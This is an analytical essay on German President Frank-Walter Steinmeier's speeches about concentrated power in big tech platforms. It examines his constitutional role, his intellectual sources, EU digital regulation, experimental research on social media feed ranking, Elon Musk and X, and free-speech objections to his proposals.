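# Frank-Walter Steinmeier on the concentration of power in big tech platforms

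## The president's office, his speeches and the ideas behind them

Frank-Walter Steinmeier has been Germany's Federal President, its head of state, since March 2017. Since at least 2019 he has warned in speeches that a few technology companies hold too much power over public debate and personal data, and he has since extended the warning to artificial intelligence (AI). He is mainly concerned with platforms, which are online services such as Facebook, YouTube, X and TikTok that carry users' posts and decide the order in which others see them. He wants democratically made law to govern these platforms. He cannot make such law himself, because the German constitution gives a Federal President few ways to influence politics other than speaking.

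### What a Federal President can do

Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the president cannot introduce bills; only the federal government, members of the Bundestag (the parliament) and the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) can. He does not direct ministers or set policy, and most of his official orders take effect only once the chancellor or a minister has countersigned them. He proposes a candidate for chancellor, formally appoints ministers and represents Germany abroad. In narrowly defined situations he may dissolve the Bundestag, as Steinmeier did in December 2024 after Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a confidence vote.

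A federal statute takes effect only after the president signs it. Presidents have rarely refused, and only when they thought a statute unconstitutional. Refusing can stop a law at least for a while, but the president has no corresponding power to bring about a law he would like. In 2020 Steinmeier withheld his signature from an act against online hate crime, which among other things required large social networks to report certain posts and user data to the Federal Criminal Police Office. He had doubts about the authorities' access to personal data, on which the Federal Constitutional Court had just set stricter limits. He signed the act in March 2021, after parliament had amended the data rules.

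The leading judgment on what a president may say dates from June 2014 and concerned Steinmeier's predecessor, Joachim Gauck. According to the court's press release, *Application by the National Democratic Party against the Federal President rejected* (2014), Gauck talked with several hundred vocational students at a Berlin school in August 2013, shortly before a federal election. Answering a student's question, he spoke about protests by the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) and its supporters against a home for asylum seekers. He said the country needed citizens who would take to the streets and "show the nutcases their limits". The NPD complained that he had broken his duty of neutrality and damaged its chances at the election.

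The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) dismissed the complaint. The judges argued that the president's task is to represent the unity of the state and help hold the community together, and that he can only do this if he is free to respond to developments in society and to choose his topics and manner of speaking. He therefore needs no special statutory permission, even when he warns of dangers and names the groups or persons he considers responsible. He may exaggerate, and he has no legal duty to base every statement on comprehensive reasons or to explain those reasons. Steinmeier is therefore not legally required to prove what he says about an algorithm in his speeches on technology, so any proof has to come from other sources.

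The president must respect fundamental rights, ordinary law and political parties' constitutional right to equal chances. But the court will object to a presidential remark about a party only if he evidently neglects his unifying role and takes sides arbitrarily. Insults that add nothing to an argument are generally incompatible with the office. The court allowed "nutcases" because Gauck had used it, in context, as a collective term for people who had learned nothing from National Socialism, and had called on citizens to oppose them by democratic means.

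The judges set a separate standard for the president partly because he has little power. He does not compete with the parties, and he lacks the government's means of influencing opinion through large-scale public information work. The same court held in *Zur Äußerungsbefugnis von Mitgliedern der Bundesregierung* (December 2014) that this standard does not apply to ministers.

Neither case was about companies. A technology firm does not stand for election, so it cannot invoke the parties' right to equal chances. The passage on naming those responsible would seem to cover a president who criticises Facebook or TikTok, but that is an inference from the reasoning. Firms also have some fundamental rights that the president must respect.

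### The speeches

Steinmeier, a Social Democrat, was already speaking about digitisation as foreign minister, an office he held from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2017. At the Global Media Forum, a conference held by the international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, he said that politics and the media were under similar pressure to draw online traffic and look good, according to the broadcaster's article *The more brutal the pictures, the greater the effect*.

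The Federal Convention elected Steinmeier president in February 2017 and re-elected him in February 2022. It consists of the members of the Bundestag and an equal number of delegates from the states. The day after his re-election, eco (2022), the internet industry's association, congratulated him and said it hoped digitalisation would be a noticeable focus of his second term. That term ends on 18 March 2027. The Basic Law allows only one consecutive re-election, so he cannot stand again.

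The speeches that bear most on the subject are these:

- 6 May 2019: re:publica, a digital conference in Berlin, on which DW reported in *Steinmeier calls out 'toxic' social media* (2019).
- 27 May 2019: the Global Media Forum again, now as president, the occasion for DW's *Social media has a 'clear responsibility'* (2019).
- 20 June 2019: the Protestant Kirchentag, a large church congress, in Dortmund, with Steinmeier's *Zukunftsvertrauen in der digitalen Moderne* (2019).
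- 17 August 2020: the start of a research project at Schloss Bellevue, his official seat in Berlin, with the Office of the Federal President's *Launch of the project "The Ethics of Digitalisation"* (2020).
- 1 March 2021: Forum Bellevue, his own series of public discussions, with Steinmeier's *Demokratie und digitale Öffentlichkeit* (2021).
- 7 February 2022: the end of the research project, with Steinmeier's *Rede bei der Ergebnispräsentation des Projekts „Ethik der Digitalisierung“* (2022).
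- 10 July 2024: Forum Bellevue, with Steinmeier's *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (2024).
- 14 February 2025: the Munich Security Conference, with Steinmeier's *Partnerships and alliances are worthwhile* (2025).
- 9 November 2025: a commemoration of the German anniversaries of 1918, 1938 and 1989, with Steinmeier's *Rede bei einer Matinee zum 9. November* (2025).
- 28 June 2026: a meeting of Nobel laureates in Lindau, with Steinmeier's *Rede bei der Eröffnung der 75. Lindauer Nobelpreisträgertagung* (2026).
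- 27 August 2026: the congress of Gamescom, the Cologne video games fair, with Steinmeier's *Rede zur Eröffnung des Gamescom Congress* (2026).

As part of the research project, more than 150 young researchers from six continents took part in eight sprints and clinics over two years on questions such as how algorithms and AI work, according to the Office of the Federal President's *Completion of the project The Ethics of Digitalisation*.

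Steinmeier treats the power of big tech platforms as part of his main theme. At Harvard in November 2019, he said that how social media change the democratic culture of debate was a key question of his presidency (Berkman Klein Center, *German President Steinmeier discusses digital technology ethics at BKC event*, 2019). In Munich in 2025, he said that the future of liberal democracy had been at the core of his presidency from the first day, and he presented his criticism of technology entrepreneurs as part of that concern.

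Steinmeier also names companies more readily than parties. In March 2021 he listed Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok. In November 2025 he discussed at length when Germany may ban a party and warned of far-right forces that were gaining support, but he did not name any party. The 2014 judgment would not have forbidden him to name one. Caution about the dignity of the office is probably as good an explanation for the difference as the law.

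### Habermas and the public sphere

Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher and social theorist who died in 2026, is the older of two thinkers whose ideas recur in these speeches. His book *Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit* (1962, translated as *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*) describes how private citizens in eighteenth-century Europe began to debate matters that rulers had until then kept to themselves. They did so in coffee houses, salons and journals. Habermas called this space between the state and private life the public sphere. In principle, people there judged an argument on its merits, whatever the rank of the person who made it.

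The later part of the book describes a decline in which newspapers and broadcasters grew into large businesses that depended on advertising, parties and firms learned public relations, and the public mostly consumed media instead of debating. The suspicion that commerce deforms public debate therefore long predates ranking algorithms. Critics such as the philosopher Nancy Fraser replied that Habermas had idealised the early public sphere, which shut out women and workers. The same objection applies to anyone who compares today's platforms with a supposedly better past. Steinmeier partly addressed it in 2021, when he granted that hardly any technology offers more chances to create plural public spaces open to all.

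Steinmeier acknowledged his debt to Habermas at a memorial event in Frankfurt on 19 June 2026. In *Rede bei einer Gedenkstunde für Jürgen Habermas* (2026), he recalled that he had first encountered Habermas in person in the late 1970s and that *Strukturwandel* in particular had impressed him. In recent years the two had talked and exchanged letters more often, and he received the last letter in February 2026. He said Habermas had taught that public discourse is a serious contest between critically tested insights, and more than an exchange of casual opinions. He applied this to political speakers, including himself, because the space for reasoned public argument is an essential part of a democratic state.

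A memorial speech is weak evidence of influence on its own, because speakers tend to stress how close they were to the dead, and Steinmeier did not mention platforms in this one. His remarks in March 2021, five years earlier, are better evidence. He spoke then of the costs of the "Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit", the title of Habermas's book, without naming Habermas. He also said that a democracy's public space should reflect the plurality of society, be open to everyone, encourage reasoned debate, make room for new ideas and political aims, supply reliable information, and strengthen citizens' Mündigkeit, Kant's term for the ability to think and judge for oneself. The title has long been a stock phrase in German, so using it proves little, but the list comes very close to Habermas's own standard.

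Habermas's theory also includes a warning that is less convenient for Steinmeier. Habermas warned of a "colonisation of the lifeworld", meaning that money and administrative power intrude on the everyday relations, such as those in families, through which people come to understand one another. In Frankfurt, Steinmeier reported the warning fully, saying that the lifeworld needs protection from economic, political and social encroachment. The warning is easy to use against data-hungry companies, but it applies just as well to a state that supervises conversation too eagerly, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to repair public debate by law.

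### Schirrmacher and the question of power

Steinmeier drew on Habermas for a standard for public debate, and on the journalist Frank Schirrmacher for the claim that digital technology shifts power over that debate. Schirrmacher, who died in 2014, was a publisher of the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. In March 2021, Steinmeier said Schirrmacher had warned as early as 2009 that the distribution of attention in digital space would become the decisive question of power. Steinmeier himself concluded that whoever has direct access to people's phones and laptops, and decides which content comes next, undoubtedly exercises power.

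The idea behind this is that almost anyone can publish online, so other people's time is now scarcer than permission to speak. A company that allots that time can decide which speakers find an audience without forbidding anyone to speak, and a constitutional guarantee against censorship does not obviously help those who go unheard.

Steinmeier opened the July 2024 forum with a question that he said Schirrmacher had pressed in his last years: had the age of "technological totalitarianism" begun, in which digital machines would deprive people of their Mündigkeit in a way never known before? The verb he used, *entmündigen*, is also the word German law long used for placing an adult under guardianship. *Technologischer Totalitarismus* was the title of a collection edited by Schirrmacher and published in 2015, after his death. Its contributors included Evgeny Morozov, Shoshana Zuboff and Jaron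 Lanier, all well-known critics of the data economy. Steinmeier said Schirrmacher had introduced many of the book's contributors to the German public.

Steinmeier did not answer yes. He said it would be cynical to treat the question as settled just because digital technology had become part of everyone's daily life. But he also said that people are not at the mercy of the technology, and that naive rejection would be as unwise as pure imitation. His restraint seems right, because totalitarianism ordinarily means a state that claims control over the whole of life and enforces it with police and prisons. A platform that records what people do and steers what they see has neither police nor prisons, and calling it totalitarian makes it harder to describe the hold it does have.

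### The laws in the background

Steinmeier rarely discusses legislation in detail, but four laws form the background to his remarks. He mentioned one of them, Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in March 2021. Parliament passed it in 2017 to make large social networks remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and report on how they handled complaints. Most of it lapsed in May 2024, when Germany adapted its law to new European rules.

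In the same speech he said that the European Union was working on a common rule book for the digital economy. He did not name any laws, but the European Commission had proposed two less than three months earlier. One of these, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires online services to act on notices of illegal content and to give reasons when they remove a post. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, for example to elections. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. Steinmeier named it at Gamescom in 2026, together with a planned Digital Fairness Act.

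The other proposal became the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest digital companies, or "gatekeepers", may use their market position. For example, they may not rank their own services above competitors' or combine personal data from different services without consent. The first gatekeepers the Commission designated have had to comply since March 2024.

Steinmeier praised the AI Act in July 2024, three weeks before it entered into force. The act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and imposes separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

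## What power he says a few companies hold

Steinmeier attributes three kinds of power to technology companies: power over people's attention, over data about people, and over the rules of politics. He does not use these categories himself. He treats the first two together in his March 2021 speech at Forum Bellevue, and the third comes from remarks he made in December 2024 and February 2025. One kind can exist without the others, since a data broker can hold a lot of data about people it never reaches, and a billionaire can sway a government without owning a platform.

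### Attention

Steinmeier began the March 2021 speech with the lie that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the American election of November 2020. He compared its spread on social media to a superspreading event in the pandemic, and said it had unleashed the armed mob that attacked the Capitol. He then explained why he thought social media had helped it along. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Social media have the most direct access to people, and with it the power to choose what they see next.
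2. Advertising pays for social media, so they need attention at almost any price.
3. Their algorithms use patterns in each user's own data and apply exactly two criteria: what will keep this person at the screen longest, and how tailored advertising can earn the most in that time.
4. Nothing seems to hold people as well as excitement, outrage, fear and anger, so the algorithms learn to make feeds ever more spectacular, even when the subject is politics.
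5. No editors, press council or competitors step in to moderate the result, as they do even for a tabloid newspaper.

Steinmeier concluded that a market with a few dominant suppliers was failing because it served people's worst instincts, and that democracy was becoming "collateral damage" of the business model. He blamed "design faults" of the dominant platforms rather than digital communication as such. This implies that somebody chose the designs and could choose others.

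He cited no research for these claims, and two steps in his argument are too simple. Ranking does not depend only on screen time and advertising revenue. In 2021, Facebook changed its algorithm explicitly to make political and civic news less visible, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). Ranking based only on those two criteria would not single out politics unless politics was bad for business. The step about competitors is also odd, since the four services he had just named compete with each other for users' time.

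### Data

In Steinmeier's argument, companies use data mainly to hold people's attention. The algorithm uses the traces people leave as they scroll to predict what will keep each of them on the screen. He said it could do this rather well, but did not take into account whether a post was true or why somebody had made it. He said little about what else a company might do with the data, and raised citizens' control over it only as a question for the panel.

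The companies also hold most of the evidence needed to check his argument, a form of power over data that he did not mention. American academics studying how Facebook and Instagram had affected the 2020 presidential election had to work with Meta, which owns both. According to New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

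Researchers who work without a company's help face other limits. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts to some people's feeds on X. They didn't have access to all the posts on X, so they took hostile ones from other participants' feeds.

### Political rules

When Steinmeier dissolved the Bundestag on 27 December 2024 ahead of an early election, he warned that external influence endangers democracy. NDTV's *German President Dissolves Parliament For February 23 Snap Elections* (2024) quotes the passage. He said such influence could be covert, as it evidently had been in Romania, where the constitutional court had just annulled the first round of a presidential election. It could also be "open and blatant", as on X, where he said it was particularly intense at the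 time. He named X but not its owner, Elon Musk, who had posted a week earlier that only the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) could save the country. The Kyiv Post reported that Musk called Steinmeier an "anti-democratic tyrant" on X on 31 December.

It is odd to group open support for a party with covert manipulation, because voters can see who is speaking and discount it. Politicians comment on foreign elections too. As foreign minister, for example, Steinmeier called Trump a "hate preacher" during the 2016 American campaign. But Musk also controls the software that ranks everyone else's posts. Steinmeier's warning is not enough to establish whether Musk used that software to help the AfD.

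Seven weeks later, at the Munich Security Conference, Steinmeier went further. According to the official English text, he said that a "historically unprecedented concentration of technological, financial and political power" was taking shape in the United States. He was greatly concerned that a small elite of businesspeople had "both the means and the desire to rewrite" much of liberal democracy's playbook, and even more concerned that some of them openly showed contempt for democratic institutions. He named nobody, but the Kyiv Post took the passage as an apparent allusion to Musk, who was then leading a cost-cutting drive for the American government. That reading is reasonable. However, the newspaper also quoted Steinmeier as saying that these people "are rewriting the rules of democracy", which is a stronger claim than the one in the official text, where he says they have the means and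 the desire but not that anyone has already succeeded.

By 2025 Steinmeier was describing people who wanted a different political order. That intention was new in his account. In March 2021 he had said that the large technology firms should have no great interest in hollowing out democracy, because their own survival depended on democracy. The harm he described then was a by-product of selling advertisements, which does not explain why anyone would want a different political order.

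### What ranked feeds select

Several randomised experiments are relevant to the 2021 argument. In one of the oldest, part of the 2020 project with Meta, researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months around the election. Others kept the usual ranked feed. The Center for Social Media and Politics reports that users with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group. Ranking by personal data does seem to keep people at the screen, as Steinmeier said.

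Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found the same on X without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay for about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Nearly 800 participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts of both feeds at the start of the study, and about 600 did so at the end. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic feed, while political activists supplied 22% and 27%. This fits Steinmeier's complaint about missing editors fairly well, since the algorithm gave less of the feed to accounts that have editors. But entertainment gained more than the activists did, rising from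 42% to 52%, which suggests that amusing users is at least as good for business as making them angry.

The evidence that outrage in particular holds attention is mixed. When Facebook users in the 2020 experiment switched to a chronological feed, they saw 43% less uncivil content, so the ranked feed had been showing them more of it. Instagram users saw no such drop. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% on Facebook under the chronological feed, from a low base of 2.6% of what people saw, so Facebook's algorithm had been limiting it. This counts against Steinmeier's claim that social media far too often reward the quick lie. A commentary on the website Tech Policy Press treated the result as a drawback of chronological feeds, but did not clear Facebook's algorithm of blame and cited other research in which divisive content was often highly engaging.

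In another of the 2020 experiments, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants then saw 31% less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less than half as much political news and knew less about current events. Much of the news they had been seeing, both reliable and unreliable, had reached them because other users shared it.

Piccardi and colleagues tested hostility more directly. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had at least some politics in their feeds. For a week, a browser extension reordered those feeds. It used a language model to identify posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, among them hatred of the other party and support for undemocratic practices, then moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. The researchers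 found no significant difference in time spent, reposts or likes, although people with calmer feeds should have spent less time on X if outrage keeps users there. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts as a whole drew more than non-political ones. The technology site The Decoder reported that participants in the study with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, but it called the drop in engagement slight.

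The trade site Social Media Today has reported research in which anger was the dominant emotion in political discourse. But anger may dominate what people write without being what keeps them reading. If the drop in engagement really is slight, a platform could tone down hostile politics and lose little. That would weaken the claim that moderation disturbs the business, and it should encourage anyone who wants the platforms to try it.

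### Whether the feeds change minds

Power over attention matters to a democracy mainly if it changes what citizens think or do, and the 2020 experiments offered Steinmeier's side little evidence that it does. Three months of a chronological feed made no significant difference to polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Iyer reports that removing reshares had no detectable effect on whether people thought the election legitimate or supported political violence, even though the experiments covered the period when the stolen-election story began to spread widely. Another experiment cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also with no measurable effect on attitudes. Only about one in five Facebook users got more than three quarters of what they saw from such sources, so Steinmeier's picture of everyone in an echo chamber was exaggerated, at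 least for Facebook in America.

These results are weaker evidence in the platforms' favour than they seem. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, as did the politicians and journalists writing for them. If ranking changes what a whole society posts, switching it off for a few thousand people will not reveal that. An average over ordinary users is also poor evidence about the small minority who might storm a parliament.

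In the experiments on X, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party about two degrees warmer after a week, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it about two and a half degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise (for participants who saw fewer hostile posts, the data are compatible with anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), and the experiments did not test X's own algorithm. The results support the general premise that whoever orders the feed has some power over its readers.

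Gauthier and colleagues did test X's own algorithm, and their result helps to explain the earlier failures. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching in the other direction had no measurable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them and seeing their posts after it was turned off. The Facebook experiment only switched ranking off, so it could have missed such an effect.

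Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users because they had chosen it over X's default. The change in views came mostly from Republicans and independents. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect partisanship or hostility between the parties. The result only partly fits Steinmeier's concern. He feared that debate would degenerate into a shouting match, but the experiment found a shift of opinion in one direction.

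### The algorithm or its owner

Twitter's algorithms leaned to the right before Musk bought the company in October 2022, months before the experiment. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology points to earlier research in which they amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. A shift in one direction raises the suspicion that the owner wanted it, but the lean may come from what users click on.

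*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often 436 politicians from eight parties posted with how often their posts appeared in X's default feed. The feed showed more posts from the AfD than from any other party. Engagement accounted for part of this, because the algorithm promotes posts that attract likes and reposts. Another part was linked to party for reasons the researchers could not identify. Deliberate help for the AfD could explain this part, but so could several more innocent causes.

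The evidence about Musk's own posts is clearer. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used the feeds of real users in the months before Twitter became X, and compared what each person saw with what they would have seen at that moment without the algorithm. The algorithm concentrated attention on far fewer accounts, and much of the difference came from the disproportionate extra exposure Musk received. Few newspaper owners can have had their own opinions delivered so reliably to readers who had not asked for them. Ranking by engagement tends to concentrate attention anyway, though. In the simulations of *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed reduced engagement overall but spread it more evenly across the accounts people already followed.

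### Concentration or the business model

In his 2021 conclusion, Steinmeier named two causes, the few dominant suppliers and the business model, and did not say which of them does the damage. Apple and Microsoft are as large as any company he criticised, but he set them apart in the same speech because they make their money differently and had called for regulation of their advertising-financed rivals. He was therefore not objecting to size alone. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, was one of his guests that day, according to *11th Forum Bellevue* (2021), a report by his office, the Bundespräsidialamt. With her present, he welcomed the fact that the European debate was no longer only about market dominance and distorted competition.

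If a regulator split Facebook into twenty networks that all depended on advertising, each would still earn more the longer its users stayed, and each would risk losing them to a competitor with a more exciting feed. Externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, arise as readily in markets with many firms as in markets with few. Fierce competition among New York's newspapers in the 1890s made them more lurid.

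In the 2020 experiments, participants with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, Iyer reports. This was only a few extra hours over the whole study, but it also suggests that a company that gave up engagement ranking on its own would lose part of its audience to competitors that kept it. Competition between these companies therefore discourages them from making this improvement.

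The best reply is that concentration removes the alternatives. People who dislike Facebook's ranking cannot take their friends and relatives to another network, so threatening to leave puts little pressure on the company, and a service with a different business model has trouble getting started. Steinmeier came close to this point when he asked how attractive alternatives could win market share against the overwhelming strength of the incumbents. Concentration also means that one firm's choices affect more people. If twenty networks split the public equally, a bad ranking rule at one would reach a twentieth of the public, and outsiders could compare it with the other nineteen. When one network has nearly all the users, even a small change to its ranking reaches nearly the whole electorate at once.

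This reply is persuasive, though it can overstate how well a dominant firm controls its own product. Facebook's ranking changes, including one meant to make politics less visible, altered the share of political posts in people's feeds but barely changed their number. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* put the effect on the number of posts at less than 1%, and this effect was not statistically significant until the third year.

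The business model helps to explain what the feeds favour, and concentration explains why they reach so many people and why so few people make the decisions about them. Neither explains much about the power Steinmeier described in Munich. Musk made his fortune from cars and rockets, not advertising. X is not dominant either. In October 2024 the European Commission decided that it was not a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Musk's influence came from his personal control of a platform that politicians and journalists use, combined with great wealth and access to a government. Breaking up Facebook or banning targeted advertising would not change any of that.

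## How he wants democracies to bind that power

Steinmeier calls his remedy the "democratisation of the digital" (*Demokratisierung des Digitalen*), by which he means that democratically made rules should govern the digital spaces where citizens get information and argue. He does not want users to vote on a platform's policies or the state to own the platforms. The phrase can stand for two aims, having elected bodies make the rules and having rules that are good for democracy. Either aim can be met without the other, because a parliament may pass a law that damages debate and a company may improve debate without a vote.

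### The demand in 2019

At re:publica on 6 May 2019, Steinmeier told Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to take more responsibility for democracy, DW reported. He wanted "democratic regulations" and clear labels showing the source of information, especially of political advertising. He also said democratising digital space was more urgent than digitalising democracy. Three weeks later, at the Global Media Forum, he called the "stranglehold of a few tech firms" on the global media landscape a danger to democracy, according to DW.

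Steinmeier had used the idea before the Kirchentag on 20 June, but he first explained it fully there. He complained that digital pioneers had for years described technology as far ahead of dusty politics. He wanted citizens to win back political space, both from coarsened language and from the "enormous concentration of power" in the "Big Five", a handful of Silicon Valley data companies. His answer to the question of who makes the rules in a democracy was "In the end, we ourselves." No citizen or consumer could regain control alone, so he looked to civil-society organisations, legislation and international agreements.

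He listed several things that he thought were already possible:

- making algorithms easier to understand and testing them regularly
- programming learning computers to work without discrimination or paternalism
- obliging companies to choose privacy-friendly default settings
- creating bodies that enforce people's privacy against large companies
- equipping police and prosecutors to pursue hatred online

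Some of this was already law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had required privacy-friendly defaults for a year, and data protection authorities existed to enforce it. Nothing on the list would have reduced the concentration of power he had just called enormous, since a company could meet every demand and stay as large as before. He did not mention mergers, market shares or breakups.

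Bitkom (2019), the German digital industry association, supported his call for a broad debate and asked him to stress the opportunities more. Supporting a debate was easy for the association because it did not commit its members to anything.

### Company rules or law

By March 2021 Steinmeier was putting more weight on the state. He said the enlightened answer to social evils was the rule of law, rules and institutions. He noted that even Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had written that "Big Tech needs more regulation". He admitted that this call might sound cynical as long as the companies did not change course, but he wanted to take Zuckerberg at his word.

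A large company may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since it can afford lawyers that a small competitor cannot. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest services. Zuckerberg's support for regulation did not last. In January 2025 he complained that Europe was institutionalising censorship, and said he would work with President Trump to resist governments that went after American companies. Steinmeier was right to treat Zuckerberg's earlier call for regulation as an opening for legislators, but it would have been a poor reason to trust the company.

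He then put several questions to his panel without answering them himself. He asked whether platforms should be liable for what users post, and how much companies' own house rules could achieve and how much needed democratically legitimised requirements and supervision. He also asked whether posts should be deleted, accounts suspended, warnings attached or targeted political advertising banned, and whether commercial platforms could put pluralist and democratic principles into practice at all.

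European law has since addressed some of these points. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is generally not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post. Since October 2025, EU rules have also required political advertisements to carry labels showing who paid for them, much as Steinmeier had asked in 2019. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising sales in the EU. Nothing suggests that his speeches caused either law.

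Liability is still disputed. At a discussion in Frankfurt on 1 December 2026, the media scholar Martin Andree said that platforms should be liable for the content they distribute and that none should have a market share above 30%, according to epd medien's *Medienwissenschaftler Andree* (2026). The media lawyer Georgios Gounalakis replied that liability would destroy their business model. He preferred to make journalism more visible in feeds and to ban addictive design. Andree's cap deals directly with concentration, which Steinmeier's list did not address.

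Steinmeier returned to these issues in February 2022, when the "Ethics of Digitalisation" project ended. Its fellows had studied automated content moderation, among other things, and in their policy papers they called for meaningful audits and more disclosure about how platforms use it. In his speech, Steinmeier did not endorse any particular proposal. He defended the project against critics who wanted Germany to work on its capacity to innovate instead, and argued that without a debate on common standards, the world would compete down to the lowest one. He welcomed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which were still going through the legislative process.

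He also welcomed a Federal Constitutional Court ruling in favour of Renate Künast, a Green politician whom Facebook users had insulted. The court overturned decisions by Berlin courts that had denied her some of those users' data. He added that it would be even better if the large platforms finally met their responsibility for democracy voluntarily.

### Impatience in 2025, self-commitment in 2026

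On 9 November 2025, Steinmeier asked, "What are we actually waiting for?" He said everyone had long known that algorithms promote outrage and radicalise people, which is a stronger claim than the experiments on ranked feeds can support. He said the debate on protecting young people from social media should not take too long and certainly should not peter out. He called for effective rules, without saying which were missing, and for "intelligent tools" that bring people together. He argued that democracy would hold its own if it insisted on enforcing democratic rules online.

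Steinmeier sounded more patient at Gamescom in August 2026. He said that games needed clear rules against glorifying violence and spreading extremist content, enforced by law where necessary. But he called the industry's own commitment "even more important", because people who work in the industry are better able to ensure that agreed standards are kept. He said that Europe was in principle on the right path with the DSA and the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law meant to address manipulative design, among other things. He wanted Europe to continue this approach confidently with providers from outside Europe too, because a location must never gain an advantage from companies putting people in danger.

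This was probably not a retreat from his 2021 position, because he was speaking to game developers, whom he credited with having accepted their responsibility. In 2021 he had said that the big platforms resisted theirs for years. But his argument about expertise would apply just as well to Facebook, where it is weak. Facebook's engineers know more about its feed than any regulator does, but their expertise does not remove the pressure from competitors that still rank posts by engagement. A law that applies to all the platforms at once might remove it.

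### The free-speech objection

Critics on the left called Steinmeier's demands censorship from the start. In his re:publica speech, he said that anyone who provides a platform for political discussion "bears responsibility for democracy, whether they like it or not". A week later, *German president calls for clampdown on freedom of speech* (2019), an article on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site (WSWS), attacked the speech. WSWS argued that he would count only opinions in line with the established parties and mainstream media as responsible. It pointed out that he had not said what he meant by agitation or unserious news, and complained that Google was already censoring the site.

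The American government has since made a similar case from the right. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, on the day Steinmeier spoke there, Vice President JD Vance accused European governments of retreating from free speech. After the European Commission fined X under the DSA that December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the decision an attack on the American people. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the two heads of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

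Some of Steinmeier's demands do not deserve the charge of censorship. A label on a political advertisement adds information without deleting any, and the German criminal code already prohibited much of the hatred he wanted prosecutors to pursue. The charge has more force against his March 2021 remarks about a "grey area" of content that is legal but harms democracy when people repeat it millions of times, such as the lie that the American election was stolen. If a state may act against legal speech because of its effects on democracy, somebody has to judge those effects, and the people in office have an interest in the answer. Britain faced the same difficulty with its Online Safety Bill, and in 2022 the government dropped duties concerning "legal but harmful" content for adults.

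The grey area remains under the DSA. The law does not require platforms to delete legal posts, but it does require large platforms to reduce risks to elections. They can do this by changing their design, or by quietly showing some lawful opinions to fewer people. A platform that could face a large fine may well choose whatever seems safest. The best reply is that a regulator can require design changes without judging opinions. For example, it could restrict autoplay or make platforms offer a feed that does not use personal data. Both rules would apply equally to socialists and conservatives.

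American law makes even this harder. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises its own free speech when it curates a feed according to its content standards. But the majority expressly left open how to treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, which are close to the purely commercial algorithms that Steinmeier described in 2021.

### Trump's accounts

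Another objection is that Steinmeier's calls for responsibility enlarge the power he wants to limit, since a company that polices political speech decides who may take part in politics. The hardest test came after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, while Donald Trump was still president. Facebook suspended him indefinitely on 7 January, and Twitter suspended him permanently the next day. Chancellor Angela Merkel's spokesman called this problematic and said that legislators, not the management of social media companies, should define the limits of free expression.

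Steinmeier did not take a position on account suspensions. In his speech seven weeks later, he mentioned them only as one of several possible interventions for the panel to discuss. He could have used the speech to explain how responsibility differs from private control, but he did not.

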